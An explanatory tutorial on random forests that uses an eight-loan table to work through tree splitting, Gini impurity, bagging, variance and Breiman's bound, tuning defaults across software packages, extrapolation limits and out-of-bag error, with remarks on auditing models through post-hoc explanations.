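# Random forests for tabular prediction, and how to audit them with explanation tools

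## Tables of data, decision trees and a small example

A random forest predicts an outcome from a table of data by growing several hundred decision trees, each on a random resample of the table, and combining their predictions. Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, gave the method its name and standard form in 2001. Forests predict well with little tuning, but nobody can follow several hundred trees at once. People who have to answer for a forest's predictions therefore examine it after training with separate tools, which sometimes give misleading results. Judging those results requires some knowledge of how a forest is built, starting with a single tree.

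### Predicting from a table

Each row of the table describes one case, such as a patient or a loan. One column holds the outcome to predict, and the others hold the features, also called variables or predictors. A learning algorithm takes rows with known outcomes and produces a model, a rule that turns any set of feature values into a prediction. Predicting a category, such as default or no default, is called classification, and predicting a number, such as the sum a lender loses, is called regression. The order of the rows carries no information, and the columns may mix fine-grained numbers with categories that have no natural order. *TabFM* (2026), a paper on a neural-network alternative, reports that models combining many trees cope well with such data and remain the main tool for it.

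The algorithm learns from the training rows. Its error on those rows is a poor guide to how well it predicts new ones, because it was trained on their outcomes. Louppe's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), describes the usual remedy, which is to set aside a random part of the table (30% as a rule of thumb) as test rows, train on the rest, and measure the error on the test rows. The error is normally the share of wrong predictions in classification and the average squared difference between prediction and outcome in regression.

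### How a tree grows

A decision tree predicts by applying yes/no tests to one feature at a time, for example "is income at most 37.5?". Each test is a split, and each point in the tree that rows can reach is a node. A new row starts at the top node, the root, and follows the test results down to a final node, called a leaf. The leaf's prediction is the most common class among the training rows that ended there, or their average outcome in regression. A leaf can also give a probability. If three of its four training rows defaulted, the predicted probability of default is 75%.

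To grow the tree, a program puts all training rows in the root, tries every feature with every threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the outcomes least mixed on the two sides. It then repeats this on each side. Thresholds in the same gap between two neighbouring values split the training rows identically, so the program tries one per gap, by convention the midpoint. It stops splitting a node when all the node's rows have the same outcome, or when they have identical feature values and so cannot be separated.

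"Mixed" needs a measure, and the general name for it is impurity. For classes the usual choice is the Gini index. If a share $p_k$ of the rows in a node belongs to class $k$, then

$$G = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k).$$

This is the chance of mislabelling a random row of the node when the label is also a random draw, in the node's own proportions. It is 0 when all rows agree. With two classes it equals $2p(1-p)$ and peaks at 0.5, when the node is half and half. For numerical outcomes the impurity is the variance, the average squared distance from the node's mean:

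$$V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2.$$

Louppe shows that for outcomes coded 0 and 1 the variance is exactly half the Gini index, so both criteria choose the same splits. The quality of a split is the drop in impurity from the parent node to its two children, with each child weighted by its share of the rows:

$$\Delta = I(\text{parent}) - \frac{n_L}{n} I(\text{left}) - \frac{n_R}{n} I(\text{right}).$$

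Choosing the split that removes the most wrong predictions works badly, as Louppe explains with a table of ten rows, two of one class and eight of the other, and three yes/no features. Whichever feature comes first, the larger class keeps its majority on both sides, so the number of errors stays at two and the three splits look equally useless. But the first feature puts five rows of the larger class in a node of their own, which needs no further splitting, while the third barely separates the classes. The Gini index reflects this difference, falling by 0.080, 0.053 and 0.003 for the three features respectively.

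The search is greedy, meaning that the program takes the best split available at each node and never reconsiders it. No efficient method is known for finding the smallest tree that best fits a table. According to *Decision Trees*, a guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, a greedy search cannot guarantee the best tree overall.

### Eight loans

The following table is small enough to check every calculation by hand. Income and debt are in thousands, and 1 marks a borrower who defaulted.

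| Loan | Income | Debt | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| B | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 1 |
| D | 35 | 9 | 1 |
| E | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| F | 50 | 14 | 0 |
| G | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 70 | 8 | 0 |

Three of the eight borrowers defaulted, so the root has a Gini index of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 0.469. Each of the two features has eight different values and so seven possible thresholds, which makes fourteen candidate splits.

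| Income at most | Drop in impurity | Debt at most | Drop in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 0.112 | 3.5 | 0.040 |
| 27.5 | 0.010 | 5 | 0.094 |
| 32.5 | 0.102 | 7 | 0.169 |
| **37.5** | **0.281** | **8.5** | **0.281** |
| 45 | 0.169 | 10.5 | 0.102 |
| 55 | 0.094 | 13 | 0.010 |
| 65 | 0.040 | 14.5 | 0.112 |

The split "income ≤ 37.5" sends loans A, B, C and D to the left. Three of them defaulted, so the Gini index there is 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.375. The other four loans go to the right, where none defaulted and the index is 0. The weighted average is 0.188, which is 0.281 lower than the index before the split. The split "debt ≤ 8.5" also separates four loans with no defaults from four with three defaults, so it lowers the index by the same amount. All other splits lower it by much less.

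A program has to pick one of the two. Scikit-learn picks at random, because it shuffles the features before each search and keeps whichever tied option it finds first, as Lemaître explained on the project's mailing list (*How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?*, 2018). The same eight loans can therefore produce two different trees.

- **Tree 1** starts with income. Among the four borrowers at or below 37.5, only B repaid, and B's debt of 4 is well below the next one, 9. The second split is "debt ≤ 6.5". Tree 1 predicts default if income ≤ 37.5 and debt > 6.5.
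- **Tree 2** starts with debt. Among the four borrowers above 8.5, only F repaid, and F's income of 50 is well above the next one, 35. The second split is "income ≤ 42.5". Tree 2 predicts default if debt > 8.5 and income ≤ 42.5.

Both trees fit all eight loans without an error.

### Readable but unstable

Either tree can be written as one sentence, and a loan officer could apply it without a computer. Breiman, who helped develop the standard method for growing trees, gave trees an "A+" for interpretability and a "B" for prediction in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), an essay on two traditions of data analysis.

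However, the two trees disagree about some applicants. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 7, Tree 1 predicts a default and Tree 2 predicts a good risk. For an income of 40 and a debt of 10, the predictions are reversed. The table contains no loans in either of these regions, so we cannot tell from the data which tree is right. The trees also suggest different explanations of what drives default, since one puts income first and the other puts debt first.

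Removing a single loan changes the tree even more. Without F, every borrower with a debt above 8.5 defaulted, and the program grows a tree whose only question is about debt. Without B, every borrower with an income up to 37.5 defaulted, and the only question is about income.

One loan is a large part of a table of eight, but the effect also occurs in larger tables. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training rows could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He explained that many different models have nearly equal error, so a slight change in the data can change which one is chosen. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime.

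Instability becomes a practical problem when someone retrains the model. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, describe a physician who works with a readable tree that analysts grew on a small set of patients. When more records arrive, the analysts grow the tree again, and the physician receives a noticeably different set of rules. Any trust the physician had in the first tree is hard to carry over to the second. Bertsimas and Digalakis propose measuring how far apart two trees are, by matching each route to a leaf in one tree with a similar route in the other, and preferring trees that lie close to the rest. On six medical data sets, this made the trees 38% more stable on average and reduced their predictive power by 4.6%. A random forest reduces instability by averaging many unstable trees, but it loses the readable rules of a single tree.

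### Why a perfect fit proves little

Zero errors on eight loans is little achievement, because any tree can reach it if the program may keep splitting. Louppe proves that further splits never raise the error on the training rows, and that this error is zero once every leaf holds a single row. The eight incomes are all different, so a fully grown tree could memorise any of the 256 possible default columns, including one filled in by tossing a coin.

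A fairer check is to grow the tree on seven loans, predict the eighth, and repeat this for each loan. The prediction for B is always wrong, because without B the table contains no low earner who repaid. The prediction for F is always wrong for the matching reason. The results for A, C and D depend on how the program breaks ties, and only E, G and H are always predicted correctly. The tree therefore makes two to five errors out of eight, compared with none on the training rows. A lender who ignored both features and always predicted "no default" would make three errors.

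This is called overfitting. The tree has fitted accidents of the training rows along with the pattern. The standard precautions for a single tree are to limit its depth, require a minimum number of rows in each leaf, or grow it fully and then prune the branches that do not improve predictions on fresh data. Without its second question, Tree 1 would give all four low earners a 75% probability of default and misjudge only B. Forests mostly do without these precautions. Breiman let the trees in his forests grow to full size and relied on combining them to cancel their errors. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) reported that for 1,000 German credit applicants, the individual trees were wrong in 33.3% of unseen cases and the forest in 24.4%.

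### Explanations after the fact, and audits

A tree with two questions can be read directly, but a forest can't, so its users have to rely on post-hoc explanations, which are summaries of a trained model's behaviour computed after training without changing the model. A score for how much each feature contributes is a typical example. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) similarly describes the post-hoc approach as building a model without regard to explanation and adding the explanation later. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) points out that a sound conclusion about the world requires both that the model describe the world accurately and that the summary describe the model accurately. The loan example adds a further difficulty, because even a perfect description of Tree 1 would be a poor guide to Tree 2, which fits the same data equally well.

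An audit is a structured check of what a model relies on, how well it works and for whom, in a form that lets others judge the result. *AI auditing* (2024) reserves the word for independent assessments against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. The auditors may work for the same company as the developers, but they must be adequately separate from them, or at least follow a process distinct from the engineering work. It must also be possible to settle with evidence whether a model meets each expectation, a condition that *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) places on every audit criterion. "The model treats income sensibly" is too vague to test, but anyone can confirm that both trees meet the expectation "A higher income with the same debt never turns a predicted repayment into a predicted default". A post-hoc explanation used in an audit must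 likewise make a definite claim about a particular model, and a second person with the model, the rows and the settings must be able to recompute the explanation and compare it with the model's predictions.

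## How a random forest is grown

A training program grows each tree in a random forest with the same greedy search used for a single tree, but it randomly picks the rows each tree learns from and the features available at each split. It makes thousands of these random choices, so retraining can produce a different forest. Anyone who wants to recompute an explanation needs the same forest.

### The algorithm

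The user supplies a table with $n$ rows and $p$ features and sets $B$, the number of trees, and mtry, the number of candidate features at each split. The program then follows three steps for each tree.

1. Draw $n$ rows from the table at random, putting each row back before the next draw. This is a bootstrap sample. Some rows appear in it several times and others not at all.
2. At the root, draw mtry of the $p$ features at random. Try every threshold on those features, ignore the rest, and make the split that lowers impurity most.
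3. Do the same at every new node, with a fresh draw of features each time, until no node can be split further. Do not prune.

To predict a new case, the program runs it down all $B$ trees. In classification, the forest predicts the class that the most trees predict. In regression, it averages the trees' predictions. If mtry equals $p$, every split considers all features, and the procedure is called bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating).

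A single draw misses a given row with probability $1 - 1/n$, and all $n$ draws miss it with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches 0.368 as the table grows. Each tree's sample therefore leaves out about 37% of the rows. These are called the tree's out-of-bag rows, and they can be used to test it.

### One tree from the eight loans

Suppose the bootstrap sample from the loan table is A, A, C, D, E, F, F, G. It leaves out B and H, two borrowers who repaid. The sample holds four defaults (A twice, C and D) and four repayments (E, F twice and G), so the Gini index at the root is 0.5.

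If the tree may consider both features, it splits on "income ≤ 37.5", which separates the two groups perfectly, and then stops. It predicts correctly for H, who earns 70, but wrongly predicts a default for B, the one low earner who repaid, because B was not in the sample.

If mtry is 1 and the draw at the root gives debt, the best available split is "debt ≤ 7.5", which puts E and G on the left and lowers the Gini index by only 0.167. If the next draw gives income, the split "income ≤ 42.5" separates the remaining six rows completely. This tree classifies both left-out loans correctly, because B has a debt of only 4 and H has a debt of 8 but a high income.

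The result was partly luck. If the second draw had included debt again, the tree would have split at "debt ≤ 13" and predicted a default for H. Restricting the features often makes a single tree worse, but it helps a forest because it makes the trees differ from one another.

### Where the method came from

Breiman published bagging in 1996. Tin Kam Ho's random subspace method, from 1998, gave each tree its own random subset of the features. Yali Amit and Donald Geman, working on handwritten character recognition, defined a very large number of geometric features and searched a random selection of them at each node. Breiman credited their work with starting his ideas, and he combined bagging with a fresh random draw of features at every node. His formal definition of a random forest was broader than this recipe and covered any collection of voting trees that differ through independent random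 draws. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar observe in *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) that the term now nearly always means the recipe.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose we collected many training tables of the same size, grew a forest on each, and predicted the same case with every forest. Across these repetitions, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single tree's prediction, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the predictions of two trees from the same forest. The trees are correlated because they learn from the same table, so misleading rows in that table push all their predictions in the same direction.

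The variance of an average of $B$ trees is the sum of $B$ variances and $B(B-1)$ covariances, divided by $B^2$. Each covariance equals $\rho\sigma^2$, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{forest}) = \frac{B\sigma^2 + B(B-1)\rho\sigma^2}{B^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2.$$

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, measured these quantities in simulations, where the true relationship is known. In one simulation, the outcome was the sum of five independent features plus noise as strong as the signal, and each of the 500 training tables had 100 rows. A single tree's variance was 7.03 both in bagging and in a forest with mtry 1. The correlation between trees was 0.15 in bagging and 0.07 in the forest. With these values, the formula gives the following variances.

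| Trees | Bagging, ρ = 0.15 | Forest, ρ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.03 | 7.03 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 1.07 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 1.05 | 0.49 |

With 500 trees, Revelas and colleagues measured 1.06 and 0.53, which match the formula except for rounding in the correlations. The first hundred trees bring nearly all the benefit. After that, only a lower correlation helps, and mtry is the setting that lowers it.

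In *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, O'Connell (2026) proves that under minimal conditions, randomizing the trees cannot remove all the covariance between them, however many trees the forest has. One reason is that different trees reuse the same rows. The other is that trees independently find similar splits, even when they share no rows.

Restricting each split to a random subset of features lowers the forest's variance but usually raises its bias, the gap between the truth and the average prediction over all those imagined tables. Averaging trees leaves bias unchanged, because the forest's expected prediction equals that of any one of its trees. In the simulation above, setting mtry to 1 halved the variance but raised the squared bias from 0.66 to 1.13. The total error, which includes about 5 units of noise that no model can remove, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63.

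### Breiman's bound

Breiman described the same tension for classification in terms of votes. A case's margin is the share of trees that vote for its true class minus the largest share that vote for any wrong class. The forest misclassifies a case when its margin is negative. The strength $s$ of the forest is the average margin over all cases. With two classes, a forest whose trees are right 75% of the time has a strength of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

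The correlation $\rho$ in the bound differs from the one in the variance formula, because the training table now stays fixed and the cases vary. Each tree scores 1 on a case when it votes for the true class, −1 when it votes for the strongest wrong class, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between two trees' scores is taken across cases, and $\rho$ is its average over pairs of trees. It is high when the trees misclassify the same cases.

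The proof takes two steps. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with mean $s$ and variance $v$ falls below zero with probability at most $v/s^2$. The variance of the margin is at most $\rho$ times the average variance of a single tree's scores, which in turn is at most $1 - s^2$, since no squared score exceeds 1. Together these give

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\rho\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2}.$$

For a strength of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.1, the bound is 30%, which is higher than the 25% error of the individual trees. Breiman called the bound "likely to be loose" and used it as a guide, according to which a forest improves when the ratio $\rho/s^2$ falls.

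Breiman tested the guide on simulated data that a single tree classifies poorly. The data had ten heavily overlapping classes and 1,000 yes/no features, each carrying very little information. A "yes" was somewhat more likely for some classes than for others. He grew forests on 1,000 rows and tested them on 4,000 more.

| mtry | Average error of one tree | Strength | Correlation | ρ/s² | Forest's test error |
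|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 2.5 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.91 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 0.83 | 2.8% |

Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, and the best possible classifier, which knows all the probabilities, is wrong 1.0% of the time. Trees that are wrong 60% of the time thus form a forest that is wrong less than 3% of the time. The bound is too loose to estimate the error here, since at mtry 10 it permits an error of nearly 90%, but the ratio ranks the three forests correctly. The forest with mtry 1 converged slowly, and its error was still falling when Breiman stopped at 2,500 trees.

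With so many weak features, a larger mtry lowered the error because the square of the strength rose faster than the correlation. But when Breiman used 208 sonar readings with 60 features, strength stopped rising at an mtry of about 4 while correlation kept growing, so the error was lowest at about 4 to 8 and then rose slowly.

For regression, Breiman proved a simpler bound: the forest's squared error is at most $\rho$ times the average squared error of its trees, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the trees' errors. The bound assumes that each tree's errors average to zero over all cases. On a table of Boston house prices, the trees had an average squared error of 26.3 and a correlation of 0.45, which gives a bound of 11.8. The forest's squared error on out-of-bag rows was 11.6.

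### More trees do not overfit, but a forest can

Breiman proved that the vote shares for each case converge to fixed values as the forest gains trees, so its error converges too. Adding more trees only brings the forest closer to that limit. The limit depends on the training table, mtry and the depth of the trees, and the proof does not rule out that the limiting forest fits noise.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "overfitting." *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests* (2021) separates two meanings: a test error that rises again as the model grows more complex, and a gap between training error and test error. Forests nearly always have the gap. According to *To Bag is to Prune* (2020), regression forests commonly explain far more of the variance in their training rows than in new rows, which would suggest overfitting in many other methods.

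A fully grown tree reproduces the outcome of every row in its bootstrap sample, provided that rows with identical features have the same outcome. Each training row appears in about 63% of the samples. In a two-class problem, a row that appears in more than half of the samples always receives the correct majority vote. *Randomization as Regularization* (Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives a formula for the probability that a row appears that often, which is above 99% for a forest of 100 trees. A forest can therefore memorise random outcomes almost as well as a single tree can, so its error on its own training rows is almost worthless as evidence of how well it predicts new rows.

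Overfitting in the first sense also occurs. *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* (2021) presents theory and experiments in which the best tree depth depends on how noisy the data are. When outcomes are very noisy, the late splits of a full-depth tree mostly fit noise, and limiting depth can improve the forest significantly. Bootstrap sampling and random feature selection often protect against this well enough on their own, which may be why textbooks still recommend full depth. *Alpha-Trimming* (2024) extends the idea by pruning trees more heavily in regions of the data where the signal is weak.

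### Why forests work: competing accounts

The variance formula is exact, but it does not settle why forests predict so well. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's standard textbook attributes the gains solely to lower variance, since a forest has the same bias as one of its own trees. Breiman, however, wrote that the accuracy of forests indicates "that they act to reduce bias", though he said the mechanism was not obvious.

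Mentch and Zhou proposed that the random feature draws act as regularisation, meaning a restraint on how closely a model follows its training data. They measured this with the degrees of freedom,

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\sum_i \operatorname{Cov}(\hat{y}_i, y_i),$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. The sum is large when each prediction $\hat{y}_i$ follows its own training outcome $y_i$ closely. For trees of equal size, a smaller mtry always gave fewer degrees of freedom. A restrained model should do best on noisy data, and this is what they found. As the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true signal divided by that of the noise) rose from 0.05 to 6, the forest's advantage over bagging shrank and finally turned into a deficit. The best mtry rose along with the ratio.

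Revelas and colleagues reproduced the pattern and explained it by bias and variance. In the five-feature simulation, forests had lower variance and higher bias than bagging at every noise level. With heavy noise, the variance was 15.15 for bagging and 8.44 for the forest, while the squared bias was only 0.38 and 0.89, so the forest had lower error. With little noise, the variances fell to 0.45 and 0.21 and the squared biases rose to 0.93 and 1.32, so bagging had lower error. The trees were less correlated in the clean data than in the noisy data, so decorrelation alone cannot explain when forests do better.

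There are two good reasons to doubt that regularisation fully explains a forest's advantage over bagging. First, Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, limited the size of bagged trees until they had the same degrees of freedom as a forest. The smaller trees did not improve on ordinary bagging at any noise level, although the forest did when noise was high. Second, Mentch and Zhou had compared mtry to the penalty in ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks all coefficients towards zero, but this comparison is weakest for greedy searches, the kind used to grow trees. Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, studied a greedy procedure that adds one feature at a time to a linear model, choosing each from a random subset. They proved that its degrees of freedom need not fall as the subset shrinks,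 and can exceed those of the procedure without random subsets.

Liu and Mazumder also explained how a forest could reduce bias, as Breiman suspected. In their example, the outcome rises steadily with one feature and drops by 1 when a second feature lies between 0.60 and 0.65. A tree needs two successive splits to isolate that band, and neither improves the fit much alone, so trees with access to both features keep splitting on the first. A forest that draws one feature at random for each split must use the second feature in about half its splits, so it finds the band. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, test error was 0.046 for bagging and 0.029 for the forest. When Revelas and colleagues repeated the experiment, the forest halved both the squared bias and the variance. But the advantage requires a hidden pattern of this kind and a clear signal. It weakens when the table contains many useless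 features, because a small random draw may then include only useless ones.

Curth and colleagues compare single trees with forests grown without bagging. They treat a forest as a smoother, a method that predicts with a weighted average of training outcomes. A full-depth regression tree returns the outcome of a single training row, while a forest averages the outcomes of several, and it averages more of them the further a new case lies from the training data. To separate this effect from noise reduction, they simulated outcomes without noise and tested on cases shifted slightly away from the training rows. Forests still beat single trees, and the best of 50 forests beat the best of 50 trees. A forest can predict intermediate values that no single full-depth tree can, and they count this wider range of possible predictions as a reduction in bias.

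By the textbook's definition, the same improvement would be lower variance, so part of the dispute is about definitions. Revelas and colleagues note that the standard split of error into bias and variance has two versions, depending on whether one averages first over training tables or over cases, and that an improvement can appear as lower bias in one and lower variance in the other. The substantive disagreement is about which data favour small random draws. They help when the data are noisy and, in the simulations of Revelas and colleagues, when features are correlated, but bagging is better when many features are irrelevant. No theory yet covers ordinary forests on all such data, so a user has to try several values of mtry and compare the errors.

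*Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) identifies another benefit of drawing a random subset of features at each split. It proves, for a simplified kind of tree, that drawing a smaller share of the features puts a tighter limit on how much predictions can change when a feature is removed from the table. *CART Random Forests as Sequential Allocation over Random Opportunity Sets* (2026) treats the draw as a chance for informative features to appear, and finds that choosing greedily among the drawn features steadies the tree's growth, whereas purely random splits let it drift.

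### Beyond the range of the data

These accounts apply to new cases that resemble the training rows. Beyond the range of the training values, changing a feature further doesn't change the forest's prediction, because every threshold lies between observed values. In the loan table, the highest possible income threshold is 65, halfway between G's income of 60 and H's of 70. An applicant who earns 70 and one who earns 2,000 therefore fall on the same side of every income threshold, and if their debts are equal, they receive the same prediction and vote shares. Differences in income below 22.5, or in debt above 14.5 or below 3.5, likewise have no effect.

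In regression, this means that the forest's prediction stays constant beyond the edge of the data. The prediction also always lies between the lowest and highest training outcomes, because every leaf returns an average of training outcomes. Suppose the outcome is exactly twice the feature, and the feature runs from 0 to 10 in the training data. When the feature is 20, the true outcome is 40, but the forest still predicts slightly less than 20. Adding trees does not help, because every tree has the same limit. Likewise, a forest trained on a decade of rising prices will forecast next year's prices at roughly last year's level.

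Agreement among the trees doesn't show that a case is close to the data, because every tree sends a distant case to the same leaf as the nearest edge of the table. Checking each column's range separately doesn't help either. An applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 15 is within the range of both columns, but no loan in the table combines a high income with so large a debt. Making predictions for such thinly covered combinations is called extrapolation, and a forest bases these predictions on the outcomes of whichever loans share the applicant's leaves.

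## Choosing the settings and checking the accuracy

Default settings for random forests differ between software packages, so two people who report "a random forest with default settings" may have grown different models. The table below compares the defaults in scikit-learn with those in two widely used R packages: randomForest, which builds on Breiman's original code, and ranger, a faster implementation. Here $n$ is the number of training rows and $p$ is the number of features.

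| Setting | scikit-learn | randomForest | ranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| mtry, classification | √p | √p | √p |
| mtry, regression | p | p/3 | √p |
| Minimum node size | 1 | 1 for classes, 5 for numbers | 1 for classes, 5 for numbers, 10 for probabilities |
| Rows drawn per tree | n, with replacement | n, with replacement | n, with replacement |
| Class weights | none | none | none |
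| Unordered categories | user must code them as numbers | splits them into two groups, up to 53 categories | treats them as ordered |
| Missing values | learns a side for them at each split | stops with an error | learns a side for them at each split |

Package updates can change the default settings. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor*, the default number of trees rose from 10 to 100 in version 0.22, so an old script that doesn't set this number may now grow more trees.

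### Number of trees

More trees cost time and memory, and overall accuracy barely improves after the first hundred or so, but individual predictions take longer to settle. Once the training table is fixed, the trees are independent random draws, so a vote share $p$ from $B$ trees has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}.$$

For a borrower whose share of tree votes would settle at 50%, the standard deviation of that share is 5 percentage points with 100 trees, 2.2 with 500 and 0.7 with 5,000. Two forests of 100 trees grown with different random seeds will typically differ by about 7 points for this borrower, so if the lender refuses loans at 50%, the seed can decide the outcome. The overall error rate may look stable while the seed still changes too many decisions, so it is worth growing the forest twice with different seeds and counting the decisions that change.

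### mtry

With 60 features, all three packages consider 7 at each split by default in classification. In regression, the default is 7 in ranger, 20 in randomForest and all 60 in scikit-learn. Considering all the features is equivalent to bagging, according to the scikit-learn documentation, so a scikit-learn user who keeps the regression default has not grown a random forest in the usual sense. The documentation cites an empirical study by Geurts, Ernst and Wehenkel to justify the default, and suggests a value such as 0.3 (30% of the features) for more randomness.

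R-bloggers' *Feature Subsampling For Random Forest Regression* (2021) compared values of mtry by cross-validation, which splits the table into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. The best value depended on the data set, and training time was roughly proportional to mtry. The article calls scikit-learn's default odd but concludes that the results can justify it. These results fit Mentch and Zhou's finding that small values of mtry help most when the data are noisy.

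Useless features are a reason to raise mtry. If only 5 of 100 features carry information, a random draw of 10 features misses all five with probability 58%, and a draw of 33 misses them with probability 13%. A simple way to choose mtry is to try values that roughly double, such as 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60, and compare the errors on rows the trees did not use.

### Leaf size and sample size

A larger minimum leaf size stops the trees from isolating single rows. In the loan table, Tree 1 puts B, the only low earner who repaid, in a leaf of its own. If every leaf must hold at least two rows, B must share a leaf with a borrower who defaulted, and that leaf gives a default probability of 50%. Like a limit on depth, larger leaves help mainly when outcomes are noisy.

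The same minimum size has different effects in different packages. In scikit-learn, the minimum applies to the leaves, and the program rejects any split that would leave fewer rows on either side. The two R packages instead stop splitting a node once it reaches the minimum size, so with a minimum of five, a node with six rows may still produce a leaf with one.

Drawing fewer rows for each tree makes the trees weaker, less correlated and faster to grow. If each tree draws $m$ rows with replacement from the $n$ in the training set, it misses a given row with a probability of about $e^{-m/n}$, which is 37% for $m = n$ and 61% for $m = n/2$. Smaller samples have an effect similar to larger leaves, so a user rarely needs to tune both finely.

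### Class weights

When one class is rare, a forest can reach a low error rate by almost never predicting it. Class weights make rows of the rare class count more in the impurity and in the leaf proportions. Scikit-learn's "balanced" option gives each row of class $k$ the weight $n/(K n_k)$, where $K$ is the number of classes, $n$ the number of rows and $n_k$ the number of rows in class $k$. In the loan table, each default gets a weight of 8/(2 × 3) = 1.33 and each repayment 8/(2 × 5) = 0.8, so each class has a total weight of 4. A leaf with three defaults and one repayment then gives a default probability of 4/4.8 = 83%, compared with 75% without weights.

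This raises the number of predicted defaults, but the 83% no longer estimates how often such borrowers default. Weighting multiplies the odds in a leaf by the ratio of the weights, 1.33/0.8 = 1.67, so odds of 3 to 1 become 5 to 1, or 83%. Weights have less effect in a full-depth forest, where each leaf holds only one class. They can change which splits the program chooses but not what a finished leaf predicts.

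A more transparent method is to leave the forest unweighted and move the decision threshold. If a missed default costs $c_m$ and a wrongly refused loan costs $c_r$, refusing is cheaper on average when the default probability exceeds

$$\frac{c_r}{c_r + c_m}.$$

If a missed default costs five times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for predicting default is 1/6, or about 17%. Anyone who checks the decision rule can then see the assumed cost ratio, but the method works only if the predicted probabilities are reliable.

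### Categories and missing values

Categories such as occupations have no natural order. With $k$ categories, a yes/no split can divide them into two groups in $2^{k-1} - 1$ ways, which is 511 for ten categories. For two classes or a numerical outcome, the program can instead sort the categories by their average outcome and try only the $k-1$ cuts in that order. Ranger offers this sorting as an option, but by default it uses the order in which the categories are stored, often alphabetical.

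In scikit-learn, users often convert a categorical feature into one yes/no column per category. A feature with 50 categories then adds 50 columns to the pool from which each split draws, and any single column separates only a small group. Numbering the categories instead keeps one column but imposes an arbitrary order, so a tree may need several splits to isolate one category.

In training, scikit-learn sends rows with a missing value to whichever side of a split gives the larger drop in impurity. If the feature had no missing values in training, new rows that lack it go to the side with more training rows. The first rule can turn a missing value into a predictor. Suppose B's debt were missing from the loan table. Among the four low earners, scikit-learn could put B on one side and the three with known debts on the other, and the tree would then predict repayment for every low earner without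 a recorded debt. If the debt was missing because of a change in office procedure, that pattern will not last.

### What tuning gains

The best evidence on how much tuning helps a forest comes from the public benchmark TabArena, in which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared models on 51 data sets. They trained forests with default settings and with 200 random combinations of settings, then chose the best combination by cross-validation within the training rows. The benchmark's ratings imply that the tuned forest beats the default one in about 70% of comparisons. Averaging the predictions of forests with several of these combinations raises this to about 76%.

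Tuning reduces a forest's error modestly. On average, the most accurate method for each data set had an error 21.0% below the default forest's and 15.9% below the tuned forest's, so tuning removed very roughly 6% of the forest's error. It also raised training time from 0.4 to 373 seconds per 1,000 rows. Trying a few values of mtry and leaf size is a sensible compromise for most users.

### Out-of-bag error

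Settings need a fair score, and the rows that each tree left out provide one without extra training. For each row $i$, let $C_i$ be the set of trees whose bootstrap sample does not contain it. The program combines the predictions of those trees only, by a vote or by an average,

$$\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{oob}} = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{b \in C_i} T_b(x_i),$$

and compares the result with the known outcome. The average error over all rows is the out-of-bag error. The 37% share of left-out rows is a limit for large tables. With eight rows, a tree misses a given row with probability (7/8)⁸ = 0.34 and leaves out 2.7 rows on average.

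Here are four trees for the loan table, the first of which appeared in the previous section. Each tree may use both features and needs only one split to separate its sample perfectly.

| Rows drawn | Rule | Predictions for the left-out loans |
|---|---|---|
| A A C D E F F G | default if income ≤ 37.5 | B default (wrong), H repays (right) |
| A B C C E G H H | default if debt > 10 | D repays (wrong), F default (wrong) |
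| A A D D F F G H | default if income ≤ 42.5 | B default (wrong), C default (right), E default (wrong) |
| B B C D D E H H | default if debt > 8.5 | A default (right), F default (wrong), G repays (right) |

Two trees left out loan B, and both misclassify it. The same is true of F. Only one tree left out D and only one left out E, and each misclassifies the loan it left out. The out-of-bag votes are right for A, C, G and H, so the out-of-bag error is 4 in 8, or 50%. When all four trees vote on all eight loans, they get six right and tie on B and F. This looks much better only because most of the votes come from trees that used the loan in training.

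Each row gets out-of-bag votes from only about 37% of the trees, so the out-of-bag estimate reflects the accuracy of a smaller forest. With the variance and correlation that Revelas and colleagues measured, the variance is 0.56 for a forest of 100 trees and 0.67 for the roughly 37 that vote on each row. With 500 trees, the difference narrows to 0.51 versus 0.53. In a forest of only ten trees, about 1% of rows get no out-of-bag votes.

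R's randomForest reports the out-of-bag error automatically, while scikit-learn calculates it only if the user sets `oob_score=True`. For regression, scikit-learn then reports the share of the outcome's variance that the forest explains, unless the user supplies another measure.

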